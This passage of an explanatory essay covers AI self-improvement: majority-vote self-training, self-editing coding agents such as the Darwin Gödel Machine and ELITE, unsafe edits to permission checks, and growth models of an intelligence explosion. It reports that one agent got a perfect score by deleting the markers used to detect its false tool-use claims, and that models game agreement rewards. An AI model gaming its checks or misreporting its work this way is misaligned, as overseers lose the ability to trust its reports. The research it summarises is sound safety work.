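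The early gains can come from a model giving its most common answer more consistently. For example, if a model gets six problems out of ten right half the time, and the right answer is also its most common one, but gets the other four right only a tenth of the time, with some wrong answer more common, its average accuracy is 34 per cent. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 60 per cent, even though the reward was wrong on four of the ten problems. It can't improve further unless training also changes which answers are most common. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) supports this explanation. It finds that majority-vote training mainly makes single answers more reliable, and that models trained on true answers still give more accurate majority answers on new problems. It also suggests that wrong votes do less harm than one might expect because each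 training step combines many different problems, and unrelated errors tend to cancel out.

The cancelling may not last, because the reward measures whether answers agree rather than whether they are true. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, maximising this kind of reward eventually makes a model give whichever answer it was originally most likely to give, right or wrong. Across many problems, the model can maximise the reward even more easily by giving the same answer to all of them. Its 32 solutions to each problem then always agree, even on problems it has never seen.

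The model that Shafayat and colleagues trained did almost exactly this. As its accuracy collapsed, its reward suddenly rose. It began to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer for every problem, so the failure looks like both wireheading and catatonia.

In another case, much of the ability survived. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion weights that trained on science problems with majority-vote rewards. Asked how much sugar to dissolve in a solution, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave its final answer as 0. It did the same with a problem about a spinning wheel. The answer 0 earned full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0. Its working showed that it could still do the calculation, but a program that checked only final answers would have scored it as unable to.

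"Wireheading" fits this case slightly less well than it fits self-grading. The model changed the answers that went into the count, rather than reporting a false grade or interfering with the count itself. Because those answers were also the standard of correctness, changing them was enough to raise its grade. Unlike the agent in the earlier examples, the model did not choose to be trained this way, and nothing suggests that it would have resisted having its old weights restored.

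### Keeping the reward honest for longer

Shafayat and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the collapse. The simplest was to set aside 1 per cent of the problems, along with their true answers, and stop training when accuracy on them began to fall. This worked because performance on different tests peaked at almost the same time. Stopping early preserves the gains but prevents further ones, and someone still has to know some of the answers.

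Another remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which could be identified without knowing any answers by choosing those on which the model's own answers agreed most. Training then continued for three full passes through the problems without a collapse, and performance approached that of a model trained on true answers to the whole set. *SeRL* (2025) also used majority-vote rewards and filtered problems by difficulty. Without the filter, the reward continued to rise while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell sharply after about 100 steps. Neither result shows how a model could use its own votes to learn from problems that are too hard for it, where it would most need help.

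Very small sets of problems also seemed safe. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model directly on 30 competition problems, its votes soon became almost unanimous and its accuracy stayed high. They think training effectively stopped then because there were no disagreements left to learn from, whereas a large set keeps supplying new problems and rewarding the model for finding a shortcut.

Replacing the changing votes with votes that the original model cast before training made training much more stable, since the model could no longer earn a perfect reward by giving one answer to everything. The fixed votes worked about as well as updated ones. But they contain all the original model's mistakes, and training would keep rewarding those mistakes even if the model learned to do better.

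## Coding agents that rewrite their own program

A coding agent is a language model plus ordinary code that supplies its instructions, tools and working routine. The model can't read its own weights, but it can read this code and has learned to write code like it. Most researchers who want an agent to edit itself therefore leave the weights alone and let the agent change the code, as the engineer-like program did with its log-reading script.

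Gödel Agent, which Xunjian Yin and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an early example. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it edits itself by monkey patching, or replacing parts of a program while it runs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that it can also edit the procedure by which it makes its edits. It therefore has much of the freedom of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine without having to prove anything first. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't require proof either, but it keeps more of the system fixed.

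### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, start with a single simple agent. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

1. A fixed routine picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
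2. A second language model, o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the parent's code. (Sometimes it works instead on a goal the designers chose, such as no longer submitting empty answers.)
3. The parent writes the improvement into its code, which produces a child.
4. The system tries the child on ten programming tasks and discards it if it can no longer edit code. Promising children get more tasks.
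5. A working child joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

If α is an agent's score, from 0 to 1, and n is its number of working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that scores 50 per cent and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, while a childless agent that scores 20 per cent gets about 0.05. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight also falls to 0.05, so the system goes back to weak agents it has not yet explored.

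The language model's weights never change. Agents can't edit the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the benchmark tests, so a child can't disable selection. The parent also survives every edit, so the procedure is closer to building a successor than to a self-edit in the strict sense.

### What the gains depended on

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair faults from real Python projects. The best agent solved 50 per cent of the test tasks, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Many of the edits were ones a human programmer might have suggested, such as letting the agent replace a few words in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Other edits made the agent attempt a task several times and use another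 model to pick the best answer.

The researchers also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The Polyglot scores in the table come from the 50 tasks used during the search, on which the best agent reached 38 per cent. Its lower score on the full benchmark suggests that part of the apparent gain was luck with those 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Children that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
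|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

Even in the full system, almost half of the edits left a program that could no longer edit code, the closest equivalent here to catatonia. These failures wasted only the time spent on them, because the parent was still in the archive. Without an archive, the system discarded children that did not work but had to continue from any that worked badly, and it made almost no progress.

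A low-scoring agent could still lead to better ones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

When the starting agent made every edit, the system still achieved about 60 per cent of the gain on both benchmarks. So most of the improvement did not require agents to become better at editing, although self-editing seems to have added something. Most of these comparisons rest on one run each, but three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result is fairly repeatable.

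Zhang and colleagues argue that the improvements are general because they carry over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 59.5 per cent on that benchmark, compared with 19 per cent for the starting agent. But the agent developed on Polyglot with o3-mini beat the starting agent on Polyglot by only about one percentage point when either Claude model replaced o3-mini. Some edits evidently worked around weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

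A separate run was meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect false claims, without fixing the fault itself. The detector was outside the agent's code, but the logging it relied on was inside. Zhang and colleagues found that such cheating was more common when agents could see how the detector worked.

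### When a good agent has poor children

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that solves more programming tasks will also be better at improving its own code. This is a reasonable guess, since self-editing is itself a programming task. Work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), by researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, challenges this assumption. As *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) summarises the point, an agent's own benchmark score can diverge from the performance of its descendants.

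Suppose one agent scores 50 per cent and its three children score 30, 35 and 40, while another scores 40 per cent and its children score 45, 50 and 55. A system that selects agents by their own scores would pick the first, even though the second has produced better children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead uses a measure called clade-level metaproductivity. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it as pooling the performance of an agent and all its descendants, together called a clade, to estimate the agent's potential for self-improvement.

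The machine's designers prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. But the true value depends on descendants that do not exist yet, so a real system has to estimate it from existing ones. A new agent has no descendants to estimate from, and an agent with only two may look worse than it is if both happened to do badly by chance.

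An agent can also have good descendants without being a good editor, because its code may be easy for any editor to improve. A cleaner test gives an earlier and a later editor the same program to improve and compares the results. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* discusses a few such tests. In one, a system called STOP had rewritten its own improvement procedure, and the new version helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on two weaker models. In another, a machine-discovered agent and a human-designed one each improved the same starting program three times. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, a result the experimenters called inconclusive.

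*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points to a system called Hyperagents, which scores agents' ability to produce better agents separately from their ability to do tasks. Like Gödel Agent, Hyperagents can edit its own editing procedure, but in the main Hyperagents experiments people fixed the tasks and the overall selection process. There is still little direct evidence that these agents get better at improving themselves.

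### Whether the failures guide the edits

Before each ordinary edit, the Darwin Gödel Machine shows o1 a task that the parent agent failed. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) used the system's public logs to test whether the edit fixes that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. The system draws the task at random from the parent's failures, so the failures it did not draw can serve as a comparison group.

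In 145 edits, the child worked and the system tested it on the failed task shown for that edit. Twelve of these edits (8.3 per cent) repaired the task, compared with the 16.4 expected if showing the failure made no difference. The repair rate for the parent's other failures was 11.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. If showing the failure had raised the repair rate by eight percentage points, this comparison would have had about a 90 per cent chance of detecting it.

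The failures may still have been useful as feedback. The designers had asked o1 for general improvements, and the agent that wrote each edit never saw the failed task. After each of three different failures, o1 proposed letting the agent edit a range of lines instead of a whole file. That change could help with many tasks equally, and the test would count it as undirected. But there is no sign in the logs that the system was diagnosing and repairing particular faults.

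The average edit did little. Among 39 working children on SWE-bench, the average change from parent to child was a gain of 1.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. A typical edit fixed about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. If the changes followed a normal distribution, roughly 44 per cent of working children would have scored below their parents. Counting the edits that produced no working agent, only about three in ten would have looked like improvements, and some of those would have been noise. (In Rong He's simulations, selection could produce the observed rise in the best score even when the average edit was worth nothing.)

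Rong He also found no sign that better agents made better edits. The gain from an edit did not increase with the parent's score, and the average gain shrank over the generations. Self-editing did help produce children that still worked. When agents edited themselves, the share of working children on SWE-bench rose from 43 per cent in the first half of the run to 55 per cent in the second. When the starting agent made every edit, the share fell from 42 to 23 per cent, perhaps because the agents it edited were less and less like itself.

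That is a form of improvement at self-improvement, and the best evidence for it in these logs. But a system that starts with 43 per cent of its children working can raise that share by at most a factor of 2.3, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent.

The logs cover one system and one pair of models, so Rong He also ran experiments in which the editor's input did include the failure. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, answered 180 reasoning questions while following three lines of instructions. It was then given one question it had got wrong, with the right answer, and rewrote the instructions. In 14 of 27 cases, the model answered that question correctly with the new instructions, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But its overall score fell by an average of 19 percentage points, from a starting score of 79.4 per cent.

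Much of the damage came from changes to a line that told the model to keep its reasoning short and specified how to present its answer. After many rewrites, the model ran out of space or gave its answer in a form that the marking program did not recognise. More generous marking and extra space recovered about half of the loss. A person who read the new instructions might well have approved them, because they contained sensible advice about the question the model had got wrong.

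The edits did better when the instructions contained a planted mistake, such as a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Edits the model made after seeing a failure then raised the score by 5.4 points on average. But another planted rule told the model to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the marking required "5". The model saw 12 failures caused by this rule, and in six it concluded that it had not followed the rule. None of the 12 edits fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

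In a second study, Rong He prevented the editor from changing the line about format and scored the results on questions the editor had never seen. The average loss from editing sound instructions shrank to a point or less, although other differences between the studies may have contributed. Over eight rounds of editing, with a check that rejected harmful changes, scores rose by about 14 points when the instructions contained the rounding rule and hardly at all when they were sound. Most of the gain came from removing one identifiable mistake, which an agent can do only once. These results come from small models and artificial mistakes, and a stronger model might find something to improve in instructions that already look sound.

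### Editing without a benchmark

Testing every child agent takes a lot of computation, and an agent may adapt to the particular tests. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that leaves these tests out. ELITE reads the current agent's code, proposes seven improvements and writes each one into a separate copy. It then compares the copies, works out which changes are compatible, and combines those in a single new agent. Automatic checks confirm that the new agent runs and can use its tools, but nothing measures how well it solves tasks until the whole process is over.

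Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark. All three started from the same agent and used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives averages over three runs. No system used the last two benchmarks in its search.

| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
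| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 | $8 |

The differences on SWE-bench Pro are tiny, since each of the 60 tasks is worth 1.7 percentage points. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines selected their agents by performance on the same tasks later used for their final Pro scores, which resembles a mild form of wireheading, and the gains nearly vanished on the other two benchmarks.

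Overfitting probably does not explain all of it. ELITE used no Pro results during its search, but it also gained far more on Pro than on the other benchmarks. Perhaps all three systems found a weakness in the starting agent that mattered especially for the Pro tasks. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE again transferred better on average, but the other two systems had only one run each and also improved somewhat on the new benchmarks.

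ELITE's success is evidence that a model can predict, to a useful degree, which changes to readable code will help, so it is a poor example of blind editing. The automatic checks were still essential. Without them, the average score across the three benchmarks fell to 52.0 per cent, below the 62.7 per cent the agent scored before any editing. The same model proposed the changes and judged which to combine, and its judgement alone did not keep broken code out.

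In the run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, five of the ten rounds led to no change, because the system either failed to assemble a set of proposals or rejected the combined agent. The first edit it accepted raised the Pro score from 60.0 to 81.7 per cent. The next four together added only 5 percentage points, and two of them made the agent worse. The system kept those two because its checks tested only whether an agent worked, not whether it had improved.

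Another test started from a more established agent running on a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. Its Pro score rose from 71.7 per cent to 73.3 after the first accepted edit, 80.0 after the third and 83.3 after the sixth and last. So the method does not always produce a large early jump. The starting agent in the main comparison had very basic tools, which probably left some large and obvious improvements to make.

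### Unsafe edits that stay in use

A system can have a good earlier version in its archive but nothing that makes it return to that version. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using small programs that must check whether an action is permitted before carrying it out. Language models repeatedly edited the programs, usually to make them use fewer resources, while separate logs recorded what the programs did. To pass, a program also had to complete the permitted work, so it could not just refuse everything.

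Suppose the original program checks permission before every action. An edited version saves time by storing the result until the user's access token changes, and it passes every test. Later, the service starts letting people lend their permissions to others. When someone withdraws a permission they lent, the borrower's token stays the same, so the edited program keeps acting without permission, whereas the original would have checked again and stopped.

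One experiment introduced such a change after four rounds of editing. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 became unsafe, although all had passed the full set of tests until then. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail by not completing permitted work, while those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The unsafe edits were silent failures because the situation that would reveal them did not exist when the system ran its tests.

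The researchers then used archive and selection code from existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, in 48 series of edits. New tests exposed the fault, but the archives still ranked programs by their old scores. In 22 series, the system kept choosing the same unsafe program up to the hundredth edit, although each of those archives contained a correct one. Choosing by current test results gave a program that passed the main tests in all 48 series, but six of these programs proved unsafe on separately written tests.

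When the system rechecked only the program that the model was about to edit, the number of unsafe programs in use stayed at 22. Rechecking the program in use reduced that number to zero on the main tests.

A second problem arose when the current program and all its proposed replacements failed. A common rule is to reject the proposals and keep the current program, but this leaves a program known to be unsafe running. This happened in 14 of the 84 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to repair a failed program. Returning to the original program would have restored safety in all 14. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that repairs succeeded more often when the model started from the original program than when it edited the broken one, although the size of the advantage varied by model.

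Reverting to the original program is not always safe. After one rule change, every program in the archive was wrong, and the only safe course was to stop until an edit produced a correct one. Rollback therefore requires testing the old version, as well as the new one, against the current rules. With such tests, the systems in the main study ended with fully correct programs and still cut running costs by more than 43 per cent, not counting the tests.

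The tasks were small, and the researchers designed the rule changes to expose this sort of shortcut, so the 22 failures in 48 don't show how often real agents would fail. All 22 came from programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, but the same problem appeared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the researchers used Casbin, a real program for managing permissions. Relying on old scores kept an unsafe version in 12 of 24 series, and running current tests removed it every time.

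## Why occasional successes do not compound, and when they would

The coding agents made most of their gains early, and Eurisko slowed down after a promising start. Those systems may just have been badly designed, but a few models with invented numbers can help show what would make any series of lucky edits slow down or speed up.

### Ten gambles without a backup

Suppose the engineer-like program has no way to undo an edit. Each edit has a 60 per cent chance of doubling the program's capability and a 40 per cent chance of destroying the program. An edit multiplies expected capability by 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, so a risk-neutral program should make it. If the edit works, the program faces the same choice again and should make the next one too. After ten edits, its expected capability is 1.2¹⁰, or 6.2, times its starting level, but its chance of still existing is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent.

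If 1,000 programs gamble like this independently, most are gone by the second edit and about six survive all ten. Each survivor is 1,024 times as capable as before, so the average across the original 1,000 is 6.2 times the starting capability, counting lost programs as zero. After 20 edits the average would be 38 times, but only about one program in 27,000 would be left.

A risk-neutral program would keep making risky edits even if it planned ahead, because every further edit raises its average outcome. A program that valued each doubling equally would refuse any edit that might destroy it, however small the chance, because no number of doublings can make up for falling to zero. Most people would probably want something in between.

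The six surviving programs have learned nothing about editing, and each one's eleventh edit still has a 40 per cent chance of destroying it. An observer could easily mistake their ten successful edits in a row for skill. Anyone who hears only about the self-improving systems that worked could make a similar mistake.

### What changes after a success

Suppose the program now has a dependable backup and tries one edit a week. Each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, so the program succeeds about once every 20 weeks, and it loses only a week when an edit fails. The long-run outcome depends on how each success affects the next one.

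| Effect of each success | Weeks for seven successes | Weeks for the next seven | Capability after all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10% of the original capability | 140 | 140 | 2.4 times |
| Adds 10% of the current capability | 140 | 140 | 3.8 times |
| Adds 10% of the current capability and halves the odds of the next success | 2,540 | 325,120 | 3.8 times |
| Adds 10% of the current capability and makes the search 10% faster | 107 | 55 | 3.8 times |

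In the first row, growth is linear, so each gain is a smaller fraction of what the program already has. In the second row, growth is exponential, and capability doubles about every 145 weeks for as long as the odds hold. The program achieves this by luck alone, without understanding any of its edits or getting better at finding them.

Arithmetic alone does not prevent lucky successes from compounding. They fail to compound only if good edits become rarer or smaller as the program improves, and its successes don't improve its search for the next edit, or its checking of that edit, enough to make up the difference. In the third row, where the odds halve after each success, the first seven successes take almost 50 years and the next seven take more than 6,000.

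In the fourth row, by contrast, the waits get shorter because a faster program tries more edits each week. Growth in this model therefore speeds up, even though each attempt still has a 5 per cent chance of success. If this could continue forever, the program would complete infinitely many successes within 220 weeks, but no real program will do that.

These effects can also occur together. If each success makes the search 10 per cent faster but lowers the odds of the next edit by 10 per cent, the program makes 1.1 times as many attempts with 0.9 times the chance, so its success rate falls to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of what it was. Growth slows, but only gradually, and the typical wait doubles after about 70 successes. If each success halved the odds instead, the search would have to double in speed every time to keep the wait from growing.

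All this assumes that the backup catches every failure. Suppose that 5 per cent of attempts still add 10 per cent to the program's capability, but another 1 per cent pass the checks and silently remove 30 per cent. A typical program then takes about 580 weeks to double, four times as long as before. If the silent failures remove 40 per cent, it slowly gets worse, even though real improvements still outnumber them five to one. (Setting a budget for errors, as in the statistical substitutes for proof, is one way to keep such failures rare.)

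### Why good edits become rarer

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher asked how often a random mutation helps an organism that is already fairly well adapted. He imagined the organism as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each trait, and the best combination of traits as another point at distance z. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction and helps if it brings the organism closer to the best point. When n is large, the chance of this is about

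P = 1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard normal distribution is less than x. With 100 traits, a mutation of size 0.2 and a distance of 1, the part in brackets is 1 and the chance of an improvement is 16 per cent. If the organism gets halfway to the best point, the chance falls to 2.3 per cent. When the remaining distance is a quarter of the original, only about one mutation in 30,000 helps.

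In a space with many dimensions, nearly every random step moves an organism almost sideways, at right angles to the direction of the best point. When the organism is far from that point, a sideways step hardly changes the distance, so even a slight movement toward the point makes up for it. When the organism is close, the same sideways step takes it much farther away.

Smaller edits solve part of the problem. If the program halves the size of its edits whenever it halves its distance from the best point, each edit's chance of success stays at 16 per cent. But an average successful edit closes only about 1 per cent of the remaining distance, so halving the distance takes about 65 successes and 410 attempts. Halving it again takes just as many attempts and achieves half as much. The program can't go beyond the best point, so its gains shrink as it approaches, whereas exponential growth would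 make them larger. An editor who knew the right direction could cover half the original distance in three edits of the original size.

Blind edits are less likely to help when there are more dimensions. With 1,000 traits instead of 100, the first edit in the example would have about a 0.08 per cent chance of helping. A network has billions of weights, but many may affect its behaviour in similar ways, so the relevant number of dimensions could be much smaller. Nobody knows what number to use for the engineer-like program.

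Fisher's model also assumes a single, fixed best point. That is reasonable for a network already trained to do well on a particular kind of task. It is less reasonable for an edit that opens up new possibilities, as a new kind of memory might, because the network then has more room to improve than before. After such an edit, the odds that the next one succeeds could rise. For ordinary blind edits to a working network, though, the model gives good reason to expect those odds to fall after each success.

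### Successes that never happened

The program may also run out of real improvements without detecting it. Suppose it gets half the answers right on a test of 200 tasks, then tries 20 edits that change which answers it gets right but not its overall ability. By chance, the edited versions' scores will have a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will look about 6.6 points better than the original.

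If the program keeps that version and tries 20 more useless edits on the same tasks, the best score so far will be about 7.6 points above the true figure. After ten rounds, it will be nearly 10 points above. The program's records would show a large early gain followed by smaller ones, like real progress with diminishing returns. On 200 fresh tasks, the final version would still score about 50 per cent.

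This noise can hide a real improvement. If one of the 20 edits truly adds 2 points, it will score highest only about one time in eight. With 2,000 tasks instead of 200, it would score highest about half the time. A better test makes the same search more productive. If a successful edit helps the program write better tests, or run them with less compute, the program's next success becomes more likely even if it understands its weights no better.

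### How lucky changes can add up

Evolution could accumulate lucky changes partly because a population survives the loss of many mutants. The 1,000 gambling programs can do something similar if the survivors can copy themselves. After the first round, about 600 are left, each twice as capable, and they make enough copies to fill the 400 empty places. After ten rounds, there are 1,000 programs, each 1,024 times as capable as the originals. The edits are as dangerous as before, and about 4,000 programs are destroyed along the way, but there is never a serious risk of losing them all.

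Sexual reproduction gives evolution a further advantage, because it can combine useful mutations that arose in different individuals. But improvements can accumulate without compounding. The copying programs grow exponentially only because the model fixes their chance of success at 60 per cent and lets every success double what came before. Under Fisher's model, improvements would also become rarer as a population adapted, unless its environment changed.

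Small gains sometimes multiply. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, each building on the previous record. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements together made training 33 times faster, an average gain of about 4.4 per cent each. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1 per cent took about 16 hours of work. The contributors it interviewed said most of the time went into ideas that failed.

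This resembles the second row of the table, with many failures and an occasional gain that multiplies the earlier ones. It may also partly resemble the fourth row, since faster training makes the next idea quicker to test. But the contributors could read the code and usually had a reason for trying an idea. They could also measure the result and go back to the old record if the idea failed. Six AI models working on the task by themselves, starting from an already highly optimised version, made only small contributions.

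### Flatline or blow up

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that when the thing being improved is also doing the improving, the process "should either flatline or blow up" (quoted on LessWrong). Steady growth would require the returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely. He also expected one improvement to lead to others, and thought an AI might come across a series of unusually easy problems. Hanson expected improvements to accumulate gradually for the most part.

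*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research group Forethought, sets out the usual way of putting this argument into mathematics. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), A stands for some measure of an AI's capability, and the speed at which A grows is

k × A^r

where k is a constant and r measures the strength of the feedback. If r is 0, growth is linear. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity after a finite time, although few people expect a real system to follow the formula that far.

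In this family of models, Yudkowsky is right that exponential growth needs an exact value of r. But growth that doesn't blow up need not level off. If r is one half, capability grows roughly with the square of time, so an agent becomes about 100 times as capable between year 10 and year 100. In a real system, r could also change over time.

What determines r? The Forethought paper describes an approach borrowed from the economist Charles Jones, in which ideas come from researchers. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of ideas, because they duplicate one another's work, and later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones. If AIs do the research and A measures how efficiently they use computers, then doubling A also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. This gives

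r = 1 + λ − β

where λ is the benefit from extra researchers and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.7, doubling the researchers produces about 62 per cent more ideas. Growth then accelerates if β is 0.5 and slows if β is 1. The faster search and falling odds in the weekly model have the same two roles. The paper notes that this is strictly a model of efficiency, since the AIs become more numerous without becoming cleverer.

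The Forethought paper cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size. A simple explanation is that more people had more ideas, which allowed the world to feed more people. LessWrong's article says that human progress is self-improvement but not recursive, because people pass on knowledge while their brains stay the same. But if the population explanation is right, growth accelerated for a very long time without anybody editing a brain. More minds and better tools can create feedback even if those minds don't understand how they work.

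### How quickly the loop can turn

Real improvements arrive in steps, because an AI has to design, build and test the next version before that version can help. The Forethought paper calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many steps fit into any finite period, so capability can't reach infinity in that period, however large each step is.

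Shorter steps have a large effect. The paper describes a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AIs take over the work of making computers faster. Suppose the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. The fourth row of the table works the same way.

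Factories take time to build and training runs take time to finish. The Forethought paper suggests that AI progress might therefore speed up while machines replace people in the loop, then settle into exponential growth at a faster rate. Progress would later level off as it neared a limit, such as the best that current hardware allows. An AI could repeatedly rewrite its own harness in seconds, but according to the paper, it probably would not get very far without changes to the model.

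According to the paper, a few measurements can't show whether growth will explode. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after. That is faster than exponential growth, but if the pattern continued, capability would still be finite at every date. Strong feedback today is evidence of more to come, but it may weaken next year.

Whether growth is exponential depends on how we measure capability. The Forethought paper uses chess ratings as an example. If a program's rating rises by the same number of points every year, the rating grows linearly, but the program's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. The claim that lucky edits don't lead to exponential growth therefore needs a stated measure. It is often simpler to check whether successes are getting easier or harder to find.

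### The feedback in AI research

Economists have begun to estimate how strong the feedback is in companies that build AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when progress would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs, such as staff and computing power. They look at algorithmic efficiency, which rises when the same capability takes less computing power to train. Their test uses an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another.

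Progress accelerates if 1 per cent more efficiency raises the speed of further improvement by more than 1 per cent, and growth fades if it raises the speed by less. Past improvements affect that speed by making new ones easier or harder to find, and by producing more capable AIs, which do some of the research. In the weekly model, proportional gains at constant odds mean that 1 per cent more efficiency raises the speed by exactly 1 per cent, an elasticity of 1.

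Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From past models, they estimate that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they assume that 15 per cent more effort eventually raises efficiency by about 15 per cent. That gain adds about one point to the index. One point of progress therefore leads to another only if it makes AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

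They estimate that a point actually contributes about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, a language model made by Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2026 that using Claude had made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. On these figures, progress does feed back into further progress, but the effect dies away. One point would eventually lead to a little over half a point more, then about a third of a point, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first.

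The result depends heavily on which estimates are used. Cunningham and colleagues also list a higher estimate, that efficiency across the whole process of building a model improves tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But they think the engineers' fourfold figure is probably too high, and labour is only one input to research. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

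It is also unclear how much an increase in engineers' productivity speeds up research as a whole, and two estimates of the increase needed to double overall progress differ by a factor of eight. Anthropic has estimated that it would take about a 40-fold increase, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up the staff's work about fivefold would be enough.

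An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been rising, and point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If a point of progress raises research productivity more now than it did in 2025, the feedback could pass the threshold even though the average falls short.

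### What could stop it again

Passing the threshold would not guarantee lasting growth. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper makes the whole about 1.8 times cheaper. Making it 100 times cheaper makes the whole just under twice as cheap, and no further improvement to that process can push the total saving beyond a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Progress speeds up until the other process accounts for nearly all of the cost.

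Easy improvements can also run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low ones. However quickly the robot picks, it will eventually run out of apples it can reach. A taller robot can reach more, so an increase in the agent's capability can start the gains again.

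AI research may also advance without much progress elsewhere. A program can measure whether code runs faster, so it can try many edits and keep the ones that help. It is harder to measure whether a model has become better at choosing which research to pursue. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate first in narrow abilities that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Those abilities could still lead to a discovery that improves the others.

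Money is another source of feedback, and it could make even a lucky edit compound. If an edit that nobody understands makes a product more valuable, its owner can spend the extra income on more computers and try more edits, though each may be less likely to succeed. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that something like this is already happening in AI companies, which use the money from better models to build larger ones. How far this can go depends on how fast the cost of the next improvement rises.

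### Evidence from inside a laboratory

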